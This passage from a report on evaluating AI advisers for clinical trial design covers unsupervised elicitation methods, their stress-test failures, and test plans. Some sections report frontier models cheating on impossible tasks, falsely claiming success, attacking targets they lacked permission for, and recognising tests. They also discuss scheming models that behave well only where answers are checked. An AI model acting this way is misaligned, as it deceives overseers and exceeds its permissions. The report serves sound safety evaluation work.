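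where α balances the two parts. Take four claims about trials: that a one-year trial can measure five-year survival, that it cannot, that ten patients are enough to detect a small effect, and that they are not. The labels false, true, false, true all follow from one idea of sound design, so a model that has this idea can predict each label from the rest. Penalising contradictions rules out lazy solutions, such as calling everything true.

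There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and adds more. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that the model rates most probable given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. ICM keeps the change if U rises, and keeps it with probability e^(−Δ/T) if U falls by Δ. T shrinks over time, so the search can escape early mistakes but becomes less likely to accept a drop in U as it goes on.

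Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapped prompting, which takes less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. The model first labels some questions without any examples. Those labels serve as the examples in the prompt for the next batch, and the process repeats.

They also tried combining the two approaches. They trained one probe simultaneously on the CCS loss for the hard questions and the labels for the easy ones, hoping the easy labels would steer it away from irrelevant patterns. Other versions pooled 128 or 256 probes and weighted each by its agreement with the rest or by its performance on the easy set.

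### What these methods achieve on ordinary benchmarks

On standard tests, ICM did about as well as training on outside labels. The table gives the accuracy of Llama models trained on labels from three sources.

| Task | Outside labels | Labels from ICM | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
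| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

For the choice between answers, the outside labels came from one human rater per example, and ICM beat them. The blog posts are the most encouraging case for the sponsor, because people got only 60% of them right and ICM, which ignored human opinion, still brought out an ability that human labels would have obscured. The researchers also used a variant of ICM to train a judge model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average the assistant scored as well as one whose judge had learned from high-quality human labels, although it did worse on mathematics and code.

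Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found that such results are easy to match. Putting examples with random labels in the prompt was enough to close 53% to 93% of the gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Bootstrapping with a check for contradictions closed 83% to 100% of it. Fine-tuning on the bootstrapped labels recovered 91% to 99% of the improvement from fine-tuning on correct labels. If random labels can close so much of the gap, the benchmarks mostly measure whether the model has recognised the task.

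When the training set grew from 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, fine-tuning on correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 points. The methods without labels mostly gained nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55%, close to guessing. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that larger training runs teach the model something new, which elicitation alone cannot do.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM. In one attempt, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. As with weak-to-strong training, stopping at the peak would have required an answer key. The result on common misconceptions may also be too high, because the software used the correct labels to decide which answers counted as consistent. If the model labelled one answer false with high confidence, the consistency rule could then reveal that others were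 false too.

ICM did no better than chance when the researchers tested it on a preference that the model had no reason to guess, which was that the better of two poems is the one that mentions the sun. The sponsor's choice of endpoint depends partly on what patients prefer, and the model may have no reason to guess some of those preferences either.

Shrivastava and colleagues say their results hold under idealised conditions. True and false examples were about equally common, no other feature stood out more than truth, and every question had an objective answer. Canavan and colleagues designed their tests to remove these conditions one at a time.

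### A professor's opinion and a sponsor's preference

In one test, researchers gave a model school mathematics problems, each with a right and a wrong solution, and asked it to pick the right one. They then added a remark that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. The remark carried no useful information because the professor was right half the time.

The professor's opinion lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. A method that was 80% accurate would lose about 10 points if it simply followed the professor on a third of the questions. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense changed it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did more damage because it is a more prominent feature to the model.

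Some of the features that caused failures were already in the data rather than added deliberately. In one set of public statements, labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning, the methods were prompted to judge whether each statement was factually correct. Every method except the pooled PCA probes, including the probe trained on number comparisons, gave answers that matched the political labels better than the factual ones. In a set of online comments, the methods were prompted to judge whether each comment was sexually explicit, but most tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. Only bootstrapped prompting avoided this, and the pooled PCA probes failed. In either case, a developer without labels for the hard set could not have known which method to choose.

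The easy set did not reveal these failures because its number comparisons never mention professors or politics. A probe could get every comparison right and still respond to mentions of either.

A sponsor might mention in its request that it hopes to use tumour shrinkage as the endpoint because this would make the trial short. Suppose the developer's easy set has 200 cases in which a sponsor states a preference, and the preference is right in 180 of them. A model that always agreed with the sponsor would score 90% on these cases. When asked about the endpoint, it would repeat the sponsor's own idea, but its answer would look like an independent recommendation.

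As with the chemotherapy template, the developer could break the link between the stated preference and the label by stating preferences at random in the easy cases. Features such as the prestige of the hospital running the trial or a resemblance to a famous protocol are easier to overlook than a stated preference.

### An archive of mostly sound protocols

Methods that learn from unlabelled examples can also go wrong when nearly all the examples are good. Canavan and colleagues tested this with sequences of ten computer commands. Some sequences did an ordinary job, and others used an ordinary job as cover for downloading and running dummy malware. Safe sequences made up 50%, 99% or 100% of the training set, and the methods then had to rank new safe sequences above new malicious ones.

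The measure was AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen safe sequence a better score than a randomly chosen malicious one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the training set was 99% or 100% safe, every method except the easy-to-hard probe scored 0.75 or less. The probe did not use that training set, so the imbalance did not affect it. On Llama 3.1 70B, it reached 0.87.

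This result favours easy labels over no labels, but it depends on the model. On the 8-billion-parameter version, a probe trained on the same number comparisons reached only 0.67, whereas CCS had reached 0.75 with a balanced training set. Detecting the difference required labelled malicious sequences.

Some differences between the safe and malicious sequences were unrelated to safety. A weaker model had written at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. The probe might have picked up on these differences, so even 0.87 may overstate how well it recognised malice.

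A lopsided set is likely to cause trouble because of a step that comes before training a CCS or PCA probe. The software subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" copies from each "yes" copy, and does the same for the "no" copies. This is meant to remove the effect of the added word. For example, an activation might be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. In a balanced set, both groups average zero, so the subtraction changes nothing. If every claim in the set is correct, the "yes" copies average +1 and the "no" copies average −1, so the subtraction leaves zero everywhere and removes the information about truth.

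On mathematics problems, CCS and PCA did much worse when the training set held only correct solutions. They did as well as with a balanced set, or better, when it held only wrong ones, although by the same reasoning they should have failed then too. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising. A developer therefore cannot predict the damage from the imbalance alone.

Archives of trial protocols probably contain few examples of the worst design mistakes, because ethics committees and regulators have usually approved the protocols that reach a public registry, and rejected drafts rarely appear there. Approval doesn't prove that a design was good, but it makes the worst mistakes less common. An unsupervised method trained on such an archive might learn to distinguish cancer trials from heart trials, for example, instead of good designs from bad ones. An easy set with planted mistakes avoids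 this problem because the developer controls how many cases are flawed.

Even a probe with the better AUROC, 0.87, would make many errors. Suppose 10 protocols in 1,000 have a serious flaw, and the scores of sound and flawed protocols follow bell curves of equal width. If the probe were set to flag 10% of the sound protocols, it would catch about six of the ten flawed ones and raise 99 false alarms. A probe with an AUROC of 0.67 would catch two or three at the same false-alarm rate.

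### Confidence on questions without an answer

The remaining test was whether a method could recognise a question that has no objective answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims, for example about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, wrong solutions very low ones, and political claims scores in between.

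To measure this, they compared how widely the scores spread in the two groups:

relative confidence = ½Var(M) / [½Var(M) + ½Var(P) + ¼(m − p)²].

Var(M) and Var(P) are the variances of the mathematics and politics scores, and *m* and *p* are the average scores. If both groups average zero and the mathematics scores are all +2 or −2, the relative confidence is 94% when the political scores are all +0.5 or −0.5, and 50% when they are all +2 or −2.

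Every method that lacked labels for the hard set scored below 60%. In the example, that corresponds to political scores of at least 1.63 in either direction, so the methods were nearly as confident about politics as about arithmetic. Some of them did well on the mathematics, with an AUROC above 0.8, so accuracy on answerable questions did not predict how they would score unanswerable ones.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same experiments. Some methods had learned to distinguish mathematics from politics instead of true from false. Others treated political claims as ordinary facts. One of these, bootstrapped prompting, is designed to find labels that are consistent with one another, and it ended up with a consistent set that marked all the liberal claims as correct.

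A probe trained directly on the mixed set, with a target of 0.5 for political claims, did much better. So the model's activations contained the information needed to treat the two kinds of question differently, but the probe had to be trained on examples of questions without answers before it could use that information.

Current evidence may not answer some of the sponsor's questions. For instance, nobody may know whether tumour shrinkage under a new type of drug predicts longer life, because no trial of such a drug has run for long enough. The model should then say that the evidence doesn't settle the question, but training on an easy set of only solved cases never rewards that answer. The developer could add cases that experts agree are open and label them "unsettled". That label can be reliable even when nobody knows which option is right. It is unknown whether a model would extend it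 to new open questions, since the successful probe was trained on the same mixture of subjects as its test.

### How much weight the stress tests can bear

The easy-to-hard results come from one very narrow easy set, number comparisons. Canavan and colleagues briefly tried adding other simple statements and saw similar performance on the mathematics test. But comparing numbers is very different from judging political statements, and generalisation tends to weaken as tasks become less alike. Settled dose-finding cases would be much more similar to the sponsor's dose-finding question, so a probe trained on them might do better.

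The study also tested only prompts and probes, not fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, and its models were versions of Llama 3.1 with no training after pretraining. Current models are far more capable and can reason at length before answering, which the study did not allow, so its percentages are not reliable estimates for them.

The researchers gave the methods two advantages that a sponsor would not have on the real task. For the unsupervised probes, they used correct labels to decide which end of the scale meant "true". They also took activations from the layer where CCS had worked best on the ordinary mathematics problems. However, the mixture of arithmetic and politics was artificial, and the sharp contrast between the subjects probably made some methods fail in ways they would not on a more uniform set.

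The failures have the same cause regardless of these details. If two rules give the same answers on every easy example, the easy labels cannot determine which one the model will follow on other examples. A better easy set leaves fewer rules that fit all its labels, but the developer can't list the ones that remain.

### What recent models do when a task is impossible

A sponsor can also ask for something that no design can deliver. Suppose its drug treats a rare cancer, only 40 eligible patients join a trial each year, and the company wants a result from two years of recruitment. That allows 40 patients per arm, but detecting a response rate of 45% against 30% with 80% power takes about 160 per arm.

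A good adviser would say that the trial cannot answer the question. A model could instead satisfy the request by raising the assumed response rate to 60%, so that the formula gives exactly the 40 patients per arm that the sponsor can recruit. Software would confirm the arithmetic, but if the true response rate were 45%, the trial's power would be about 29%.

There is no published measurement of how often models do this in trial design, but developers have measured similar behaviour on coding and computer tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from the companies' own reports on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of its attempts. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates of cheating:

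| Impossible task | Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | None against cheating | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding problems | Told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer | None against cheating | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer | Told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Telling a model not to cheat usually reduced cheating, but Opus 4.6 cheated more on the computer tasks when given that instruction. In July 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models tested by the UK AI Security Institute had cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

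The newest models do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that combined extremely difficult or impossible hacking problems with a planted easier target that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the figures as 48% and 0%. Astra was also better at admitting problems. When a task needed a web search and the search tool was unavailable, it failed to mention this about a tenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did. That matters to a sponsor who has asked for a design that reflects the latest evidence.

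Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using. Averaged over the 25 scenarios, the cheating rate varied widely between models, with GPT-6.2 Astra cheating in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

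A model that shows no failures in one test may still fail in another. GPT-6 Astra made no forbidden attacks in OpenAI's test. OpenAI's system card also includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, which gave Astra difficult hacking problems in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out using the internet. OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

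The easy set for trial design should therefore include impossible requests. The trial with 40 patients per arm is a good example because anyone can verify that the stated assumptions are incompatible with the number of available patients. The correct answer is to say so without changing the assumptions.

### Models that can distinguish checked questions from unchecked ones

The failures in the stress tests do not depend on the model recognising which of its answers people can check. A model that could recognise this might behave well on the easy set because people can check its answers there, a reason that doesn't apply to the hard set.

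Ordinary training could produce such a model without any intention to deceive. Suppose software scores a model's sample-size calculations, while people score its advice on endpoints. Training then rewards calculations for being correct and advice for being persuasive. The model can easily tell the two kinds of question apart, so it may learn to calculate accurately while giving endpoint advice that is only convincing. Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to leave mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

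A more worrying possibility is that a model is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. It might give good answers where it expected them to be checked and pursue its own objective elsewhere. Canavan and colleagues did not study models that deliberately interfere with efforts to draw out the truth, and there is no evidence that any model schemes when it designs trials.

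Recent models often recognise tests. In OpenAI's simulation of ordinary coding work, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, separately tested Astra for deception and sabotage and found this awareness in 41% to 51% of cases, depending on how much the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

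Written reasoning may not show everything, so Anthropic also examines its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the test conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2 contained signs that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic for not reporting how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The effect could be small. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor when OpenAI left out every coding task on which either model had mentioned a test.

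Recognising a test is also different from recognising that a question has a known answer. A model might think the sponsor's request is a test and answer it carefully, or think an easy case is a real request. But both abilities depend on noticing clues in the prompt, and there is little reason to think that recognising questions with known answers is harder.

Good results on easy cases can't rule out a model that behaves selectively, for a reason that Bayes' rule makes precise. Compare a model that is careful everywhere with one that is careful only on checkable questions:

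odds of "selective" after the results = odds before × P(results | selective) / P(results | careful).

If the selective model always recognises a checkable question, both models produce the same results on the easy set, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 20 should still give the same odds after 10,000 perfect answers.

Easy cases can help expose a selective model that sometimes misjudges which questions people can check. Suppose it misclassifies 5% of the easy cases as uncheckable and gives a visibly bad answer each time. Its chance of answering 200 cases without a slip is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,000, so a perfect record would be strong evidence that the model is not of this kind. That evidence is weaker the better a model is at recognising what people can check.

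Trial design gives such a model plenty of clues about which questions have settled answers. Sample-size problems state every input and settled dose-finding cases fit a published rule, while the sponsor's request does neither. A developer can remove superficial clues, such as textbook wording, by writing the easy cases in the style of real requests. But a model that knows the field well could probably still recognise them.

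## Testing the system when the hard answers are unknown

Suppose a developer has trained a model on settled dose-finding cases and on protocols with planted mistakes, and it does well on new examples of both. The sponsor now wants to know whether it can choose an endpoint. Nobody has the right choices to compare with the model's, because if they did, the developer could have trained on them. Bowkis and colleagues illustrate this problem with a model meant to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. As a proxy for that task, it is trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests measure honesty badly, the model can become excellent at predicting their results without getting any better at designing experiments, and its scores will not show this.

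Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Researchers could learn enough about generalisation to predict carry-over without measuring it, though the conflicting results from exam questions and chess suggest this is some way off. Or people could get better at evaluating the true task itself. Their evaluations might be too slow for training, which needs many labels, but fast enough for testing, which needs fewer. For example, a panel that spends a week on each endpoint decision could check 30 cases but not label 5,000.

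Until one of these works, developers have to rely on substitute tests. Each test has answers of some kind, but it differs from the sponsor's real question, which limits what a good score shows.

### The hardest cases that still have labels

The simplest substitute is to keep the hardest labelled cases out of training and test the model on them, as in the earlier comparison of dose-finding cases. Grouping these cases by how many facts an expert had to work out also shows how quickly the benefit of training fades. Suppose training on the easiest cases adds 12 points when there is one such fact, 8 when there are two and 4 when there are three. That trend suggests training would add nothing when there are four. Gains of 12, 11 and 12 would be much more reassuring. With 150 cases per level, the test would detect a large drop in the gain but could easily miss a gradual one.

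The developer should score the model by balanced accuracy, as Tang and colleagues did. The developer should not use these cases to make any decision about training, including when to stop, because the test would then no longer be independent of training.

Even a clean test has a bias that more cases can't remove, because even the hardest labelled cases are ones that experts managed to settle. The sponsor's endpoint question is unsettled because it depends on a forecast and on what patients prefer, so it differs from those cases in kind, not just in difficulty.

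Labelled cases also tend to come with the relevant facts already assembled. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), a study of how models gather clinical evidence, ten models were right 91.0% of the time when they had the complete case and 74.2% of the time in a prospective condition. The study tested diagnosis rather than trial design, but a developer who gives the model every relevant fact may get a similarly inflated score. Some of the held-out cases should therefore be as incomplete as real requests are.

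### Supervisors who know less than the scorers

The second substitute is the "sandwiching" experiment, in which less expert people supervise the model and more expert people score the result. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) was an early trial. The researchers looked for tasks that specialists could do but that neither the model nor unaided non-specialists could do well. They used MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and a time-limited version of QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. Participants answered the questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant, and did substantially better than both the assistant alone and their own unaided attempts.

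This is encouraging because it shows that people can benefit from an assistant they cannot fully trust. The later experiment by Wen and colleagues is less encouraging, since preference training made their evaluators accept more wrong answers. An important difference is that people in the earlier experiment could question the assistant and push back, while Wen's evaluators judged finished answers from models trained to win approval. The sponsor's reviewers could be in either position, depending on how the developer builds the system.

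To run this test for trials, a developer could ask junior statisticians to work through settled dose-finding cases with the model, without seeing the specialists' answers. Suppose the juniors get 55% right alone and 70% with the model, and the specialists get 90%. The model has closed 15 of the 35 points between the two groups, or 43%. The developer should also record how often the juniors approve the model's answers and how often the specialists mark them correct. If more training raises the juniors' approval from 70% to 80% while the specialists still mark 65% of the answers correct, the training has made the model more persuasive but no more accurate, which the juniors' ratings alone would not show.

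Bowkis and colleagues recommend tasks of this kind for research because expert evaluation supplies the ground truth. For the sponsor, this is also the test's weakness, because it cannot detect errors that fool the specialists. The test assumes that specialists fall short of the truth in the same way that juniors fall short of specialists, which may well be false. Juniors mostly lack knowledge that somebody else has, whereas specialists' errors may be habits that the whole profession shares, and a method that helps with missing knowledge may not correct those habits.

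If a model already does as well as the specialists, scorers cannot use the specialists' answers as the answer key. The scorers need some other advantage over the model, such as a week to study each case or data that appeared after the model gave its advice.

### Ruling out wrong answers

Experts who can't name the best endpoint may still agree that some options are wrong. The trial may be too short to measure one of them, or a regulator may already have refused another for this disease. A list of ruled-out options is a partial label. Its advantage over the other substitutes is that it applies to the hard questions themselves.

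Suppose a panel considers 20 endpoint questions with five options each and rules out two options per question. A model that chose at random would avoid every ruled-out option with probability 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000, so a perfect record would be strong evidence that a model is doing better than guessing. But panels seldom rule out the usual choice, so a model that always copied the most common endpoint in past trials would probably have a perfect record too, and the test could not distinguish it from a model with good judgement.

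Partial labels also set an upper bound on the share of the model's recommendations that are sound. If a panel correctly rejects 8 of 100 recommendations, at most 92% of them are sound, and the true figure could be far lower. If the panel rejects none of the 100, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate at which it would reject the model's recommendations is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%.

Developers can get clearer labels by pairing a design with a copy that is worse in exactly one respect. In the sponsor's trial, for example, both versions might use tumour shrinkage as the endpoint, but in the second the doctors who judge the scans know which treatment each patient received. An expert can tell that the second version is worse without knowing whether tumour shrinkage is the right endpoint. Developers should show the model each pair in both orders, so that they don't mistake a habit of choosing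 the first option for judgement. In half the pairs, they could add to the request that the sponsor prefers the worse version, to test for the deference that Canavan and colleagues found.

A panel may rule out a good idea because it is unfamiliar. When most cancer drugs were chemotherapies, many experts would probably have rejected a dose well below the maximum tolerated one. It is safer to count a rejection only if the panel gives a reason that someone else can check. Bowkis and colleagues mention the Delphi method, a structured way for experts to deliberate, as one way to improve such judgements, but doubt it would be enough on its own.

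### Results nobody has published

The last substitute is to have the model predict trial results before anyone publishes them. The answers eventually arrive and don't depend on experts' opinions. The results must be unpublished because asking a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites research showing that a model told to "forget" later events does not behave like one that never learned of them.

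*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for testing predictions of clinical trial results before they are public. It covers randomised drug trials in the American registry and runs four challenges a year, which anyone can enter with any method. Entrants submit predictions before a three-month window opens, and the platform scores them only on trials whose first public results appear during that window. The paper also released a training set of 7,292 older trials and two test sets, Winter 2025 and Summer 2025. The summer set has 857 questions about 240 trials, none of which had public results before 31 August 2025.

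Establishing that a trial's result was not yet public takes a surprising amount of work, because a press release or a patient's blog may mention the result years before it appears in the registry. Wang and colleagues began with more than 10,000 trials, and a quick search for any results at all narrowed these to about 2,000. They then used two language models to search the web for results from before the cutoff date, and used a separate search engine and four databases of medical papers to find anything the models had missed. For each document, software worked out the earliest plausible publication date, and GPT-5 checked whether the document described the same trial and reported results. The researchers excluded any trial with even one result from before the cutoff.

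To test this process, the researchers looked up every surviving trial in Embase, a subscription database that their search had not used, and found no early results. They also investigated 50 trials by hand, spending two to four hours on each. They found nothing for 49. For the other, they found a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn, so they removed that trial. One doubtful case in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, but the Embase check makes a rate that high unlikely. A physician-scientist also reviewed 100 of the answers that GPT-5.4 had derived from published results and agreed with 99.

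There are three types of question. Superiority questions ask whether the treatment did significantly better than the comparator on a given measure. Endpoint questions ask whether the trial, or at least one of its arms, met a given endpoint. Comparative-effect questions ask whether the treatment did significantly better, significantly worse or neither. The balanced accuracies for Summer 2025 include these:

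| Method | Superiority (662 questions) | Endpoint (146) | Comparative effect (49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.7% | 58.2% | 64.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7% | 57.9% | 49.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, given similar past trials | 74.1% | 62.7% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 71.9% | 59.5% | 59.8% |
| o3-mini, searching the web | 74.0% | 62.8% | 92.8% |
| Simple neural network | 67.6% | 67.8% | 85.9% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 67.2% | 49.3% |
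| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 33% |

GPT-5 beat the neural network by six points on superiority questions, but the win is less impressive because logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, came within a point of GPT-5. On endpoint questions, GPT-5 lost to the neural network by almost ten points. This loss is less certain than its size suggests, because the answer was "no" for only 37 of the endpoint questions. Each score would have a standard error of four or five points even if all 146 questions were independent, and many of them come from the same trials. All seven of the conventional methods in the paper beat GPT-5 on these questions, which makes a chance result less likely, though they all learned from the same training set.

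The comparative-effect scores mean very little. The correct answer to 46 of the 49 questions was "no significant difference", and one of the other two possible answers was correct for only one question, so that question alone is worth 33 points of balanced accuracy.

Wang and colleagues give one example of how recall can inflate a score. Claude Opus 4.5 was trained on text up to August 2025, so it may have seen some of the Winter 2025 results. It led o3-mini and GPT-5 on several measures on the winter set, but lost most of those leads on the summer set. Most of its drop on endpoint questions, from 80% to 58%, probably has a cause other than recall, because GPT-5 dropped from 78% to 58% on the same two sets and Wang and colleagues do not mark it as contaminated.

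These scores are all from 2025 models. Zheng and colleagues later found that their stepwise method consistently beat asking models such as GPT-5 for a direct prediction on questions from the same summer set, so the table doesn't show the limit of what AI can forecast. The first live challenge took predictions until 31 May 2026, with its leaderboard due in early September and the next one in early December.

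### Forecasts with the drug hidden

A model may forecast trials well for reasons that have little to do with the treatment. When Wang and colleagues scrambled one kind of information at a time, logistic regression's performance fell most for the descriptions of the endpoint and the comparator. The next most useful facts were where the trial took place and what type of organisation sponsored it.

Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, measures how much a forecast depends on the drug. The task is to predict the difference between two arms of a trial, such as the difference in the share of patients who respond. Each model makes the forecast twice, once from the full protocol and once with every field that identifies the treatment removed. The study then calculates

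interventional skill = 1 − (mean squared error with the drug shown) / (mean squared error with the drug hidden).

The test used 878 comparisons from 655 trials. Claude Sonnet 5 had 57% less squared error than a forecast that always gives the average effect when it was shown the drug, and 46% less when it was not. Its interventional skill, the proportion by which showing the drug reduced its error, was therefore 1 − 0.43/0.54, or about 20%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 31%. Two weaker language models scored 8%, barely distinguishable from zero. A conventional model trained on the registry did worse when it was given the drug than when it wasn't.

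The 20% probably underestimates what the model knows about drugs. The rest of a protocol often reveals the treatment, and a language model could name the hidden drug's class 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. When Koyun swapped the two arms, Sonnet 5 reversed the direction of its forecast in 86% of cases, so it was evidently using the treatment. But it may also have been drawing on published results in its training data. Koyun could rule this out only for an older open model, Llama 3.1 70B, on 217 comparisons from trials completed after its training data ended. Its skill on those comparisons was 1%, with an interval from −10% to 12%, which is too wide to show whether it could forecast results it had not seen.

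The same method could help test a model that advises on trial design. A developer could hide the endpoint or the comparator instead of the drug and see how much worse the forecasts become. If the forecasts hardly change, the model is not using the parts of the design that the sponsor is asking about.

### Forecasts in economics

Newer models have done well at a similar task in economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans that researchers had registered before running their studies, nearly all of them randomised experiments. The models had to forecast the size of each effect without web access. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers that first appeared in 2026.

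GPT-6 Astra answered the 862 questions from papers released since May. Its average error was 0.098 standard deviations of the outcome, and half its errors were below 0.053. Small errors partly reflect small effects, so comparing Astra with simple rules is more informative. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The models' uncertainty estimates also seemed roughly right. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time.

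If the same average error applied to the sponsor's drug, it would be about 4.5 percentage points on a response rate near 30%. Predictions that accurate could catch a wildly optimistic assumption, but could not tell a response rate of 40% from one of 45%. There is no evidence that this accuracy carries over to new drugs. An economist's intervention, such as a change in a shop's prices, resembles things people have written about at length, while a new drug may do something in the body that no text describes.

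The sample may also make the models look better than they are. Vivalt started with 14,103 possible questions and could match, standardise and keep only about a tenth of them. The study concentrates on well-documented experiments, which may be the easiest to forecast, and forecasts were generally better for experiments with longer plans. Leaked results are a smaller concern. The models reported no memory of any result in the sample, though they recognised some from papers that Vivalt had excluded because of earlier disclosure. They still beat the average-effect rule after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those the models had forecast best.

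For a sponsor, this kind of test has one clear advantage over *CT Open*. The sample-size formula needs a forecast of the drug's effect, whereas the answer to a yes-or-no question about significance also depends on the size of the trial.

### Why a good forecaster may choose a bad design

Accurate forecasts of results would help the sponsor decide what effect to assume, but they would not show that a model can choose a design, because the design most likely to succeed is often not the best one. Koyun points out that a trial's success depends on the trial's power, its endpoint and the sponsor's strategy as well as the size of the drug's effect. Zheng and colleagues give the example of phase I trials, which succeed more often than phase III trials because their endpoints are typically easier to meet.

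The sponsor can make its trial more likely to succeed by comparing the drug with an outdated treatment. With 160 patients per arm, a drug with a 45% response rate has about an 80% chance of significantly beating the standard treatment, which has a 30% response rate. Against an outdated treatment with a 20% response rate, its chance is over 99%. A perfect forecaster would predict that the second trial is more likely to succeed, even though doctors could not use its result to decide whether to switch patients from the treatment they use now.

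Forecasting tests also cover only trial designs that somebody chose to run. A model could be very accurate on these and still be wrong about an unusual design that no sponsor has tried, where its advice might be most valuable.

### How little one trial's success reveals

A sponsor might hope to skip the substitutes and simply see whether trials designed by the model succeed. Chance makes this much harder than it sounds. Suppose the drug has a 50% probability of working. A trial of a drug that doesn't work still produces a false positive 2.5% of the time. One design has 80% power and the other 60%, which is a large difference by the standards of trial design. The probability of success is

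P(success) = P(works) × power + P(does not work) × 0.025.

The better design's chance of success is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.025, or about 41%, and the worse design's is about 31%. A single success is therefore only about 1.3 times (0.41/0.31) as likely with the better design. Someone who initially thought the trial equally likely to have used either design would be 57% sure after a success that it had used the better one, and 46% sure after a failure.

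The formula for sample size gives the number of trials needed to tell the two designs apart, with each trial now playing the part of a patient:

n = 2.80² × [0.4125 × 0.5875 + 0.3125 × 0.6875] / 0.10² ≈ 360.

That is 360 trials of each design, or 720 in all. *Phase III wins in May span gene therapy, gout, and pancreatic cancer* (Lanier, 2026) reports that the news service BioWorld tracked 83 phase III readouts across all diseases in May 2026. At that rate, the comparison would need every phase III readout for nearly nine months.

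Most of the noise comes from whether the drugs work. When a drug doesn't work, both designs almost always fail, so half the trials provide almost no information about which design is better. If every drug worked, about 80 trials of each design would be enough. With half the drugs still ineffective, comparing designs with 80% and 75% power would take about 6,000 trials of each. No company will ever run enough trials to learn from its own success rate whether an AI adviser has raised the power of its designs from 75% to 80%.

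Comparing two endpoints measured in the same patients within a trial avoids some of this noise, because the drug's success or failure affects both. Before the results appear, a developer could ask the model which endpoint is more likely to show a significant difference. Zheng and colleagues used pairs like these for training, and new pairs could serve as a test. A good score would show that the model can predict how the choice of endpoint changes the result, but not which endpoint matters more to patients.

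### A minimum test plan

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes precautions that apply to all of these tests. The developer should write down the questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results, and test a locked version of the model. Each case should start in a fresh session, so that earlier cases can't influence it, and should contain only information that would have been available when the decision was due. The developer should also run each case several times, because the same prompt can produce different answers, and a model that recommends a different endpoint on each run has failed regardless of which endpoint is right.

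The numbers and stopping rules below are judgements based on the calculations in this section, and a sponsor with an unusually dangerous drug should set stricter ones.

| Test | Minimum size | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest labelled cases, kept out of training | 150 cases | The trained model is no better than the untrained one, or its gain disappears at the hardest level |
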